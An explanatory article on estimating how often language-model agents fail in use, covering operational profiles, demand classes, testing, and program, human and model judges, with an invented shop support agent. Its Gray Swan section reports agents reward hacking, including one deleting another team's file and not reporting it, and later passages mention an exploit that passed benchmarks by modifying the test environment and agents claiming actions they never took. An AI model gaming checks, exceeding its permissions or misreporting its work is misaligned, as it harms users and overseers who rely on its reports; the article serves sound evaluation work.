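# Estimating how often language-model agents fail in real use

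## What does a failure probability for an agent mean?

A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. An agent is a language model that has been given tools, such as a database search or a payment system, and a goal to pursue over several steps. It uses a tool, reads the result, and chooses the next step, repeating this until it stops. Agents make mistakes, and a company that wants to offer one to customers needs some idea of how often. One way to state this is as a failure probability, the chance that the agent fails on a task drawn from those its users will bring.

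The method comes from software reliability engineering, a field that has spent decades estimating how often programs fail in use, including the programs in nuclear protection systems. The American standard definition of software reliability is the probability that a program runs without failure for a stated period in a stated environment. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, carried the definition over to language models by counting future tasks where the standard counts time. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, draws out a consequence: the same model can be reliable for one group of users and unreliable for another, because the two groups ask for different things. (Zhao also co-wrote the earlier paper, so the two works are not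 independent voices.)

### The terms, and an invented agent

Suppose an online shop has a support agent that answers questions about orders, pays refunds and changes account details such as delivery addresses. The example and its figures are invented.

A demand is one complete task put to the system, from its start to a defined end. For the support agent, it starts when a customer opens a conversation, and the shop has to decide where it ends. In a similar example about billing disputes, Zhao ends a demand when the agent gives an adequate answer, the agent hands the customer over to a human, the customer gives up, or the exchange reaches a fixed length limit. The choice of unit changes the failure rate. Suppose a conversation has eight replies and the sixth promises a refund that the shop does not owe. That is one failure in eight if the shop counts replies but one in one if it counts conversations,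 and the second figure is closer to how the shop would treat the mistake in its accounts.

A run is one execution of the agent on one demand. In live service the agent runs once on each demand, but testers can run it on the same demand a hundred times.

A failure is a run in which the system does not deliver the specified service. Somebody therefore has to write a specification, including when handing a customer over to a human counts as a failure. If it never counts, an agent that hands over every customer has no failures. If it always counts, an agent fails even when it rightly passes on a suspected theft. Zhao would also grade failures by severity, since an awkward phrase matters less than materially wrong advice. A claim can then be limited to failures above a stated grade.

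The oracle is the procedure for deciding whether a run failed. It may be a program that compares a refund with the order record, a person who reads the transcript, or another model. Oracles make mistakes, so the recorded number of failures can differ from the actual number.

The last element is the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of demands and their surrounding conditions in actual use. For the shop, it would include how many customers want a refund, and how many write in Spanish or while the payment system is down.

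### The formula

Write P(x) for the share of demand x in the operational profile, and f(x) for the chance that a run on x fails. The failure probability p is the average of the second weighted by the first:

p = Σ P(x) · f(x), summed over all demands x.

Nobody can list every demand, so the shop groups demands into kinds. The failure probability for a kind is an average over the demands in it.

| Kind of demand (invented figures) | Share of use | Chance that a run fails | Contribution to p |
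|---|---|---|---|
| Order questions | 70% | 0.4% | 0.28% |
| Refunds | 20% | 1.6% | 0.32% |
| Account changes | 10% | 4.0% | 0.40% |
| All demands | 100% | | 1.00% |

Account changes make up a tenth of the work and two fifths of the failures. A second invented shop installs the same agent, but its customers move house a lot, so its profile is 40% order questions, 30% refunds and 30% account changes. If the demands within each kind resemble those at the first shop, the failure probability there is 1.84%, even though the software is the same. A tester who wrote equal numbers of test cases for the three kinds would get 2.0%, twice the first shop's figure. That would be right for a shop whose requests were split evenly among the three.

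Real models show much wider spreads than these. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on two sets of reading-comprehension questions, and Zhao gives its scores as 90.9% on one and 55.2% on the other. A user would get a wrong answer about 13% of the time if nine in ten tasks resembled the first set and the rest resembled the second, and about 41% of the time if those proportions were reversed. These mixes are illustrative, as were the ones the researchers tried, but the scores were measured. Someone who measured f(x) precisely but assumed the wrong mix of tasks could still be wrong about p by a factor of three.

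Chance enters the formula in two ways, through which demand arrives next and through what the model does with it. A conventional program that always gives the same output for the same input and internal state involves only the first, so f(x) is either 0 or 1, and p is the total share of use that falls on inputs where the program fails. Zhao gives two reasons for using probability even though nothing in such a program is random. The assessor does not know which inputs trigger a failure, and does not know which inputs will arrive in the future.

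A language model usually adds the second kind of chance because it draws each part of its reply at random from a list of likely continuations. The same refund request can end well one time and badly another, so f(x) can lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

The failure probability p does not distinguish a system that always fails on certain requests from one that occasionally fails on any request. If a conventional refund program breaks on every order paid with two cards, and such orders are 1% of the total, its failure probability is 1%. An agent with a 1% chance of failing on any request has the same failure probability. The program fails the same customers every time they try, but one repair helps all of them. When the agent fails, a second attempt will probably succeed, though there may be no particular fault to repair. Most real agents lie somewhere between, with some requests they nearly always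 handle and others they handle only now and then.

A failure probability of 1% therefore means little unless we know whose demands, which failures and which version of the system it covers. Zhao gives an example of a complete claim for the billing service. A version passes, for the customers described by a given profile and for one conversation, only if the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of a failure of severity three or worse is below 2.5%. The procedure for computing this bound gives a figure at or above the true probability 95% of the time. The 2.5% threshold is hypothetical. Specifying the other details prevents two people from correctly quoting different numbers for the same agent.

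### From one demand to many

Users seldom care about exactly one demand. Reliability over n demands is the probability that the next n demands all go through without failure. If p is known and the demands are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not alter the chances of the next, each demand succeeds with probability 1 − p and the probabilities multiply:

reliability over n demands = (1 − p)^n.

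With a failure probability of 1%, this gives about a 90% chance of no failures over ten demands and 37% over a hundred. Whether 1% is good enough depends on the number of demands. A customer who contacts the invented shop three times a year has a 97% chance of a year without a failure. The shop, with a thousand conversations a day, should expect ten failures daily. To have a 90% chance of no failures in a hundred demands, the shop would need to reduce p to roughly 0.1%.

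Both conditions in that formula limit which agents it covers. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues assume independence for tasks that each start in a fresh session without memory. They exclude agents whose tasks affect one another through memory or tools, which they say need a fundamentally different model. This rules out many agents. The invented support agent qualifies only if it starts every conversation afresh and nothing it does for one customer, such as making a wrong change to a shared record, affects another.

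The formula also requires p to be known. Suppose the shop thinks it equally likely that the agent never fails or that it fails on 2% of demands, so its average estimate is 1%. The chance of no failure in a hundred demands is 100% in the first case and about 13% in the second, which averages to about 57%. The formula with p = 1% gives 37%. The forecast therefore depends on how unsure the shop is about p, as well as on its average estimate. This is one reason Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues criticize earlier statistical work on language models for estimating the failure probability without carrying its uncertainty into forecasts of future operation.

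Converting a failure probability per conversation into failures per hour requires knowing how many conversations arrive each hour, which depends on the customers. On an ordinary afternoon the invented shop receives 50 conversations an hour, so an agent that fails in 1% of them fails once every two hours on average. On the day of a sale the shop receives 400 an hour, and the same agent averages four failures an hour. A manager who watches failures per hour will think the agent broke, even though it still fails in 1% of conversations.

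For some systems, though, the hourly rate is the natural measure. An agent that watches stock levels all night or a program that controls a chemical process has no obvious demands to count. Engineers describe continuously operating systems by failures per hour, or per mile for a vehicle, and model failures as events scattered over time rather than as results of a series of yes-or-no trials. Zhao stresses that an hourly failure rate and a probability of failure per demand are not interchangeable.

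### Reliability, safety and security

A low failure probability does not make a system safe, because the probability counts every failure that meets the definition equally, whereas safety concerns unacceptable harm. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point out that a reliable system can be unsafe and an unreliable one safe. A support agent that gives up and passes the customer to a colleague at the slightest doubt may fail a fifth of its demands and hurt nobody. Another agent may fail only once in fifty thousand demands, but in that failure give a woman's new address to the man she moved away from.

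When every failure is dangerous, the two questions become the same, and the safety literature uses a quantity closely related to p, called the probability of failure on demand. In the international standard IEC 61508, this is the chance that a safety function, such as an emergency shutdown, cannot work when the plant needs it. The arithmetic is the same as for the support agent, but the definition of failure is much narrower and the tolerable probabilities are usually far smaller.

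Security differs from both because it assumes an opponent. The operational profile records how often ordinary customers make each kind of request, but a thief's requests don't follow those frequencies. If one wording in a million tricks the invented agent into paying a refund to a stranger, honest customers will almost never use it, so it will barely raise p, but a thief who finds it will use it repeatedly. A failure probability can support a case about safety or security, but Zhao holds that such a case also needs its own analysis of hazards and threats.

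### Testing to find faults and testing to measure them

Suppose the shop wants to test its agent before opening day. It could use fault-finding testing, in which testers choose demands to provoke failures so that developers can fix the causes. The testers might try a refund on an order paid half by gift card, a customer who changes his mind twice, or an address with two flat numbers. A good tester might make the agent fail in 30 of 100 such cases. That 30% mostly measures the tester's skill at provoking failures, so it is not an estimate of how often the agent will fail for customers.

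The other way is operational testing, in which the shop samples demands as they occur in use, so seven in ten tests are questions like where a parcel is. Most of these tests will pass, and the developers will learn nothing new from them. But the proportion of tests that fail estimates p, as long as the sample follows the profile, the oracle is accurate and the runs are independent. Zhao calls the two activities debug testing and acceptance testing, and adds that one campaign can serve both purposes. Testers may try failure-prone cases more often than users would if they then reweight the results to correct for the imbalance.

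The classic evidence for keeping the two apart is Adams's 1984 study of nine large IBM software products. A fault is a defect in the system, as distinct from the failure it causes when the right input comes along. About a third of the faults observed in those products, as Zhao reports, belonged to a class that caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use on average. (Nobody waited that long. With 5,000 installations running, a fault of this kind turns up somewhere about once a year.)

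The following arithmetic is Zhao's illustration, not a measurement. A fault that strikes once in 5,000 years adds 0.0002 failures a year. Removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 a year, while removing a single fault that strikes once in five years lowers it by 0.2, ten times as much. By the same reasoning, a product with hundreds of known bugs may be more reliable than one with three, so estimating a failure rate from a list of bugs requires knowing how often each bug causes a failure.

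Adams's finding rules out inferring reliability from the number of faults, but rare faults can still be worth finding. A fault that occurs once in 5,000 years matters if it empties a bank account or if an attacker can trigger it at will.

### What the Gray Swan cheating rates measure

Published test results for agents are often percentages, which readers may take for failure probabilities. For example, in December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. One of its benchmarks covers reward hacking, which means taking a shortcut that passes the check on a task without doing the task properly. Scores range from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the Gemini figure and details of the design. Gray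 Swan tests each model on 25 scenarios across 11 simulated environments and runs every variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

According to the tracker, the score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. In the formula, f(x) is the share of runs with cheating in scenario x, and every scenario has a weight of 1/25. Faisal describes the score as a percentage of scenarios, which cannot be right for Astra, since a single scenario out of 25 is already 4%.

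This design is sensible for comparing models, because all of them are tested on the same scenarios with the same weights, and Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. The difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too big to be due to chance. Smaller differences are less reliable. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, for example, but Faisal's interval for it runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

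Estimating a rate in deployment would require different weights. Gray Swan picked the 25 scenarios because they are informative about cheating, and no firm's customers bring those tasks in equal shares. The average can also hide large differences between scenarios. A model that cheated in 20% of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would score 0.8%, but a firm whose daily work looked like that one scenario would see cheating in 20% of its runs. The rate in deployment also depends on how often an opportunity to cheat comes up. If 5% of the invented support agent's demands offered a shortcut of the kind tested, and if the rates carried over unchanged, an agent built on Astra would cheat on 0.04% of its demands and one built on Gemini 3.8 Flash on about 3%. These figures would still leave out honest mistakes that also affect customers, such as misreading an order and refunding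 the wrong amount.

The rates depend on which tasks are chosen. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, has its own benchmark, CheatBench, and IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives its result for Claude Opus 5.5 as 11%, compared with 4.1% on Gray Swan's scenarios. Both numbers could be right, because they are averages over different tasks, with different rules for what counts as cheating. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make sure we can learn much from such results outside the settings of the test.

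Gray Swan argues that even the low scores should be taken seriously. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's report as saying that the rate to aim for is very close to 0%, because agents get such chances many times a day in ordinary work. By the formula for n demands, an agent that cheats at 0.8% of its opportunities, independently each time, has a 15% chance of cheating at least once in a day with 20 opportunities and an 80% chance in a day with 200. The argument is sound, but its strength depends on how many opportunities an agent gets each day, which the benchmark does not measure. For the invented support agent, that number depends on the shop's customers and systems, so it has to be counted at the shop.

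## What will the agent be asked to do, and how often?

An operational profile lists the kinds of work an agent will meet and the share of each. John Musa of AT&T Bell Laboratories published the standard procedure for building one in 1993. The analyst starts with the organisations that buy a system, then breaks this down into the groups of people who use it, the modes it runs in, the functions those people need and finally the operations the software performs. The analyst gives each branch a share and multiplies the shares along the path to an operation to get that operation's share of the total.

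Suppose a quarter of the invented shop's conversations come from small businesses that buy in bulk, and 44% of these are about refunds, compared with 12% of conversations with private customers. Refunds then make up 0.25 × 44% + 0.75 × 12% = 20% of all conversations. Estimating by customer group takes longer than counting refunds directly, but it helps when the mix of customers changes. If the shop plans to double the share of business customers, it can expect refunds to rise to 28% before the change appears in its logs.

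*How is an Operational Profile Developed?* (1999), a slide from Musa's later teaching, begins with who or what can start an operation. Its example is a telephone product called Fone Follower, whose operations can be started by a subscriber, the telephone network or the system itself. An agent's tasks can start in the same three ways. A customer may open a conversation, the parcel carrier's computer may report a lost package and ask the agent to arrange a replacement, or the agent may run its own nightly check for unpaid refunds. If the shop listed only what customers write, it would miss the tasks started by the carrier's computer and by the agent itself.

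### Dividing demands into classes

Conventional software has a fixed set of operations to count. An agent accepts free text, so nothing in the software limits what people can ask of it, and someone has to decide how to sort those demands into classes. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) propose grouping demands of similar difficulty, using features that predict difficulty, such as the type of task, how hard the input is, and whether the evidence needed for an answer is available.

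When classes are defined by topic alone, the failure rate for a class can change because the mix of tasks within it changes. The invented agent fails on 1.6% of refunds. That average could come from a 0.5% failure rate on ordinary refunds, which make up 90% of the total, and an 11.5% failure rate on refunds for orders paid with two cards, which make up the other 10%. If two-card orders doubled to 20% of refunds before Christmas, the failure rate for refunds would rise to 2.7%, even if refunds remained the same share of all conversations.

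Pietrantuono, Popov and Russo (2020), in *Reliability Assessment of Service-based Software under Operational Profile Uncertainty*, describe the profile in two stages: the probability of each class, and the probability of each input within its class. A limited log can give a fairly accurate estimate of the first. They consider it infeasible to estimate the second for every input, and assume that it stays the same when the class shares change. The two-card orders break that assumption. Putting these orders in their own class makes the assumption hold again, but adds one more share to estimate.

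A class also has to be recognisable before anyone knows the right answer. Tunctürk and colleagues ran into this in their case study, in which models read a chemical's official hazard statements from a web page. They sorted chemicals into those with one hazard statement and those with several. All the failures fell in the second class, so the split did predict difficulty. But the number of statements is part of the answer the system has to find, so nobody could use it to sort a log of incoming requests. They say a real deployment would need a stand-in that is visible beforehand, such as the size of the molecule. The shop can identify its two-card orders in advance, because the order record shows how the customer paid.

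### Adding the conditions

The same request can be easy or impossible for an agent, depending on the conditions at the time. Zhao mainly studies language-model services that can't take actions, but lists what a profile for an agent would have to add: the state of the environment, which tools are available, what the agent has permission to do, and when humans step in. There is a precedent in telephone software, where Juhlin (1992), in *Implementing operational profiles to measure system reliability*, split a profile into a configuration profile, for how customers set the system up, and a usage profile, for what they did with it. For the shop, the configuration profile might record whether the agent can pay large refunds without approval and whether it carries over notes from earlier conversations.

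Conditions and requests are often correlated, so the shop cannot just multiply their separate frequencies. Suppose refunds fail 1.3% of the time when the payment system works and 30% of the time when it is down, and that it is down for 1% of the hours in a month. Multiplying gives the 1.6% in the earlier table. But customers write in when payments fail, so 4% of the refund conversations might arrive during that 1% of the hours. The failure rate for refunds would then be 2.4%, and the overall failure probability would be 1.17% instead of 1.00%. The profile should therefore use the share of requests that arrive during an outage, which can be much larger than the share of time the outage lasts.

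Each added condition multiplies the number of classes. There are 72 combinations of three kinds of demand, two languages, a payment system that is up or down, three levels of permission, and a customer who is new or returning. A log of 2,000 conversations averages fewer than 28 per combination, and some combinations will have none. The shop should therefore keep only the distinctions that change the failure rate enough to matter, and merge the rest. Zhao suggests judging a profile by whether it helps predict what happens in later operation. The shop can use this test to check whether a distinction was worth keeping.

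### Counting, and the range around a count

Next the shop samples its logged conversations and counts how many fall into each class. Suppose an early trial produced 40 conversations, of which 2 were account changes. Their estimated share is then 5%, half the share assumed in the table, but the estimate is imprecise because the sample is small.

A Bayesian analyst would combine the count with a prior, a distribution that states what she believed about the shares before seeing the log. With the usual choice, the Dirichlet distribution, the prior acts like a number of imaginary conversations added to the real ones, and she has to say how many of them belong to each class. Tunctürk and colleagues argue that such a belief is rarely defensible when the log is small. They use a variant called the imprecise Dirichlet model, which fixes only the total weight of the prior, s, and lets the division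 among classes vary. If m of the M logged demands belong to a class, its expected share is lowest when none of the imaginary conversations belongs to it and highest when all of them do:

m / (M + s) ≤ expected share ≤ (m + s) / (M + s).

With s = 2, account changes, which appeared in 2 of 40 conversations, have an expected share between 4.8% and 9.5%. If they had appeared in 100 of 2,000, the range would be 5.0% to 5.1%. The formula also covers kinds of request missing from the log, such as a report of a stolen account. The upper bound on their expected share is 4.8% after 40 conversations and 0.1% after 2,000.

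These ranges show how much the expected share depends on the choice of prior. They are not margins of error, because they leave out the chance variation in which conversations were sampled. The range from the 40 conversations excludes 10%, but a class with a true share of 10% will appear two or fewer times in 40 conversations about 22% of the time. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.6% to 17% for 2 in 40, and from roughly 4% to 6% for 100 in 2,000. Pietrantuono and colleagues account for sampling error by using the whole distribution of possible shares to estimate the failure probability, but they have to choose a single prior.

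Neither method can correct a bad log. Before the launch, the only records may come from human staff, and people may ask an agent things they would never have telephoned about. Zhao adds that records are often thin for important groups of users and that privacy rules limit what a company can keep. Labelling errors also distort the estimated shares. If a program sorts the conversations and mislabels one in twenty order questions as an account change, account changes will appear to make up 13.5% of conversations when the true share is 10%, however long the log is.

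### How much a wrong profile matters

When a share δ of the demands moves from class i to class j, the failure probability changes by

δ · (f_j − f_i),

where f is the failure rate in each class. If the shop had put account changes at 10% when they were really 15%, and order questions made up the difference, its estimate would be too low by 0.05 × (4.0% − 0.4%) = 0.18 percentage points. The share was wrong by a third of its true value, and the failure probability by less than a sixth. If all classes failed equally often, errors in the profile would not matter at all.

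Studies of conventional software differ on the size of the effect. Pietrantuono and colleagues report in their review that Musa found the error in the reliability estimate to be less than a fifth of the error in the usage probabilities in 99.4% of the configurations he studied. Chen and colleagues found that the error in the estimate grew in proportion to the error in the profile. The reviewers attribute the difference to the models and case studies used. The two findings are also compatible, since in the formula above the error grows in proportion to δ, but slowly if the classes have similar failure rates.

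Pietrantuono and colleagues give an invented example in which the effect is large. A service with five classes of request handles 4,000 requests and fails five times. If the least reliable class made up 40% of use instead of 10%, and a more reliable class fell from 40% to 10%, the expected failure probability would double from 0.26% to 0.52% with the same test results.

In the chemical study, the profile mattered less. Tunctürk and colleagues assumed that a fifth of requests would concern chemicals with one hazard statement. Their range for the failure probability of a system of three voting models was 2.6 percentage points wide, and it widened to 3.8 points when they let that share vary between 5% and 35%. Most of the width came from uncertainty about the models, which they had tested on nine chemicals. A team in that position would gain more from further tests than from reading more logs,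 and the shop can make the same comparison before deciding where to spend its time.

### What published usage data can and cannot supply

A company without logs could look for a profile in published data on other AI products. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe a report by OpenAI as the most comprehensive data on how different groups use ChatGPT. They also point to Clio, Anthropic's system for collecting statistics on AI use while protecting users' privacy. Figures on all ChatGPT users come close to a profile of OpenAI's own product, but they would be of little use to the invented shop because they don't show how many of its customers want a refund, how often its payment system is down or what its agent has permission to do.

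Such data can still suggest classes that a company had not thought of, and give a rough starting point for a general-purpose assistant. But Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues did not turn them into a profile. They set the weights in their main experiments by the sizes of four public test sets, which gave coding 15% of use and reading comprehension 85%. Those sizes reflect how many questions the test makers collected, and the researchers say such weights are not suitable for real deployments.

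### Does reliability belong to the model or to its users?

Zhao argues that a failure rate applies to a particular user population and a particular version of the service. Users differ in what they require as well as in what they ask for, so a reply that satisfies one group may count as a failure for another. Musa (1999) had already defined a failure as system behaviour that departs from what users need. Zhao also cites PRISM, a dataset that documents how preferences and judgements differ across cultures. The people who grade an agent's test runs should therefore share the standards of the people it will serve, or at least know them.

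Taken to its limit, this argument would require a separate figure for every customer, which nobody could estimate. Zhao's remedy for small groups is partial pooling, a statistical method that uses data from other groups to improve the estimate for a group with little data, while preserving some of the difference between them. If even that is too speculative, an assessor can use several plausible profiles and report the range of results.

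The users matter more when a model's accuracy varies more from task to task. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, the same two reading tests as GPT-4o, and it scored 90% and 84%. The change of mix that raised GPT-4o's failure rate from about 13% to 41% raises Sonnet's only from about 11% to 15%. Zhao is right about both models. Still, someone who knew nothing about the users could predict Sonnet's failure rate to within a few points, but could be badly wrong about GPT-4o's.

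The GPT-4o result needs some caution because the model is old, the mixes were assumed, and its score on the harder test is strangely low. GPT-4o scored 55.2% on that test, while GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper version, scored 82.0%. The paper's description of its own graphs contradicts its table of scores by ranking GPT-4o above GPT-4o-mini on that test. GPT-4o may have lost points for something other than reading ability, such as how a program extracted the answers. The arithmetic is valid for any model with scores that far apart, but GPT-4o's true scores may not have been.

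### The same demand in different words

Even if the shop has its classes and shares exactly right, two customers can make the same request differently, one in a tidy sentence and the other in a long complaint with the order number in the middle. Zhao contrasts language models with a calculator that ignores spaces, which returns the same answer for "17+25" and "17 + 25". A language model may respond differently when only the form of a request changes. Zhao therefore adds a second distribution below the profile, for how often a given group of users expresses a demand in each of its possible forms. The failure rate for a demand is then the average of the failure rates for its forms, weighted by how often each form occurs.

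The best-known evidence that form matters is a 2024 study by Sclar and colleagues, who changed the format of prompts for LLaMA-2-13B without changing their meaning. The prompts included a few worked examples, and accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. This was the largest gap, and the model, which Meta released in 2023, is now very old. As Zhao points out, the result also does not show how often format causes failures in use, because that depends on which formats people write.

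*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) is closer to the work of the invented agent. It has 20 tasks in scheduling, travel booking, customer support and online shopping, and a program checks whether the simulated database ends up in the right state. Gupta gave agents the tasks in their original wording and in altered versions, with synonyms, reordered conditions, irrelevant details and corrections partway through. The success rate fell from 96.9% to 88.1% for agents built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and from 95.0% to 88.8% for agents built on GPT-4o.

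The Gemini figures correspond to 5 failures in 160 runs before the changes and 19 in 160 afterwards, so the failure rate nearly quadrupled. If half of a company's customers wrote like the original versions and half like the altered ones, the agent would fail in 7.5% of runs, more than twice the rate for the original versions alone. The result is limited because the 160 runs come from only 20 tasks and both models are from 2024. Some of the alterations also do more than reword the task. A customer who changes the delivery date halfway through is arguably making a harder request, which the company might prefer to put in a separate category.

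Gupta also deliberately disrupted 15% to 20% of tool calls. When the only fault was a timeout, where a tool does not answer in time, the agents still completed 98.75% of the tasks. With rate limits, where a tool refuses requests because too many have arrived, they completed 93.75%, and some gave up when they could have tried again. Each figure comes from 80 runs, so the difference is 4 runs, too few to establish which fault is worse. To estimate how often customers would see failures, the shop would again need its own data, here on how often its tools time out or refuse requests.

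The simplest way for the shop to get the right mix of wordings is to test with a random sample of real messages from its log, which will contain spelling mistakes and odd formats in the right proportions. If it instead writes one clean test for each class, it has to add variants and estimate how common each one is. Zhao warns against adding variants to a random sample without adjustment, because variation already in the sample would then count twice.

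## How do you tell that a run has failed?

Conventional software usually comes with a specification that defines the correct output for each input. An agent has to draw its rules from the request, the company's policies and common sense. In the refund example in *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), the agent may have to ask for confirmation before paying and report back afterwards, although the request mentions neither. A language model asked to fill in the missing rules can add too many. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) found that models writing marking schemes invented requirements that nobody had stated, so agents lost marks even when they had done the whole job.

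### Writing down what counts as a failure

For refunds at the invented shop, a usable definition of success would start with the end state, in which the order record shows one refund of the authorised amount to the card used for payment. It would then list what the agent must not change, such as the delivery address and other customers' orders. Rosset and colleagues ask whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. They assume such a user would forgive an agent for rounding $5.95 to $6, but not for buying a warranty along with the product.

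An agent can reach the right end state without following the right procedure. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated support desk that requires an eligibility check before every refund. An agent that skips the check and pays an eligible customer produces the same refund and reply as one that followed the procedure, but it might have paid an ineligible customer too. Catching such failures requires including the required steps in the definition of success, which can change the results a lot. According to Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Cao and colleagues found procedural violations in 27% to 78% of the runs that a customer-service benchmark had counted as successes.

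An agent can act well and still fail because a login page or an out-of-stock product blocks the task. Rosset and colleagues therefore score how well the agent acted separately from whether the user got what they wanted. Their judge scored an agent built on GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, as acting well on 63.5% of one set of web tasks and achieving the user's goal on 39.9%. A failure probability meant for customers should count every missed goal, even when another system caused the failure, because the customer still didn't get what they wanted. The score for acting well is more useful to developers deciding what to fix.

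You also need a rule for when a refusal or a handover to a human counts as a failure. At Mohammadi's support desk, a handover is right if the order is ineligible for a refund and wrong if it is eligible. Zhao describes a study by Zhou and colleagues in which models adapted to follow instructions gave more correct answers, but also declined fewer questions and gave more wrong answers that looked plausible. The adaptation made the models more reliable if a refusal counts as a failure, but less reliable if only a wrong answer does.

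The invented shop might use these severity grades:

| Grade | Example from a refund conversation (invented) |
|---|---|
| 1 | The reply is correct but clumsy |
| 2 | The agent hands over a simple refund that it should have paid |
| 3 | The agent pays the wrong amount, or reports a refund that it never paid |
| 4 | The agent pays a stranger or reveals another customer's address |

In Zhao's billing example, grade 3 and above includes false reports that a dispute is resolved, materially wrong advice, and leaks of account details. The shop should keep a dated copy of each version of its rules, because a stricter rule raises the measured failure rate even if the agent hasn't changed.

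### Checks by program

A program can check the shop's records before and after a run against what the definition requires. It should rely on evidence that the agent cannot fake. Zhang and colleagues trust the database over the transcript, because an agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without cancelling it. They also mention an exploit that scored 100% on three well-known benchmarks without solving any tasks. It worked because the official tests ran in an environment that the agent could modify.

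Checks also misjudge honest runs. For *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), experts read 112 runs from τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and found that the benchmark's checks had failed 8 good runs and passed 3 bad ones. In one task, a customer cancelled two flight reservations and asked what the remaining ones cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the check looked for the text "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights. In another, a customer wanted to return two orders, and the agent handed the conversation to a human without returning anything. That run passed because the check did not explicitly require a return.

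Other audits found many good runs among the recorded failures. Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, reviewed failed runs by agents built on OpenAI's GPT 5.5. In the best of four set-ups, the program had accepted 51 of 165 runs, and reviewers found 12 more that had completed the task. Across the four set-ups, the program had rejected between 15.5% and 24.6% of the good runs. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, found that 15.3% of 150 failures were recorded wrongly, because the check rejected acceptable work or because nobody could have completed the task. Errors varied with the type of check. On one benchmark, checks that match answers and page contents wrongly rejected 5 of 23 runs, while on another, checks of specific database fields produced no detected errors in 24 runs. Neither team reviewed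 runs that had passed, so their figures leave out failures that the checks missed.

Vaghasiya and colleagues also built a checker that tests the database first and uses a model only for questions such as whether the reply was adequate. It agreed with experts on 401 of 420 runs, and all 19 disagreements were successful runs that it marked as failures. This is excellent for comparing agents, but the checker still raised false alarms on 5.2% of the 365 successful runs, which is ten times the failure rate that a careful team might hope to measure.

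### Human reviewers

Most of these audits treat human judgement as correct, although people are slow and often disagree. The experts in the audit by Vaghasiya and colleagues needed about 11 minutes per run. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), two to four people labelled each of 931 runs on phone apps, and pairs of them agreed 88.4% of the time. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), two reviewers agreed on whether a run was complete in 89.2% to 98.6% of cases, depending on the agent.

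High agreement can be partly luck. Two people who each pass 95% of runs at random will agree about nine times in ten. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For the outside reviewers hired by Rosset and colleagues, it was only 0.53 to 0.57. When those reviewers saw a model judge's verdict and reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their outcome judgements, nearly all from success to failure. Rosset and colleagues conclude that the reviewers had missed failures, though some may have deferred to a confident explanation.

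Definitions of failure also differ. Rosset and colleagues re-examined 30 runs that reviewers for another dataset had labelled as successes, and by Rosset and colleagues' own rules, 8 were failures.

### Model judges

A model can judge thousands of runs that nobody has time to read. Two numbers describe its accuracy: sensitivity (Se), the share of failures it catches, and specificity (Sp), the share of good runs it passes. Rosset and colleagues compared three judges on the same 106 web runs. Mohammadi tested one small model in two ways on 400 simulated support runs, 300 of which had a planted fault.

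| Judge | Runs | Se | Sp |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge, using GPT-4o | Web | 40% | 88% |
| WebJudge, using o4-mini | Web | 60% | 88% |
| Universal Verifier, using GPT-5.2 | Web | 92% | 69% |
| Small model, shown only the request and reply | Support | 61% | 67% |
| Same model, told to check every step | Support | 86% | 100% |

The Universal Verifier, which Rosset and colleagues designed themselves, almost never marks a failed run as successful, but it marks nearly a third of successful runs as failed. A single accuracy figure would hide the difference between these error rates. The best judge in the study by Wang and colleagues matched the final human label on 90.9% of runs, and they found that one underlying model tended to judge too strictly and another too leniently. About half the runs in their collection were failures, so the 90.9% figure doesn't establish how accurate the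 judge would be if one run in 200 failed.

A judge's sensitivity, the share of faults it flags, can be misleading too. In Mohammadi's test, the judge that saw only the reply flagged 34% to 76% of faults of four kinds that didn't change the reply. It could not have detected these faults, and it flagged the matching fault-free runs just as often. When the same model was told to check every step, it caught all of those faults and flagged none of the 100 clean runs. But it caught only 9 of 50 cases in which the agent had added an invented promise to its reply.

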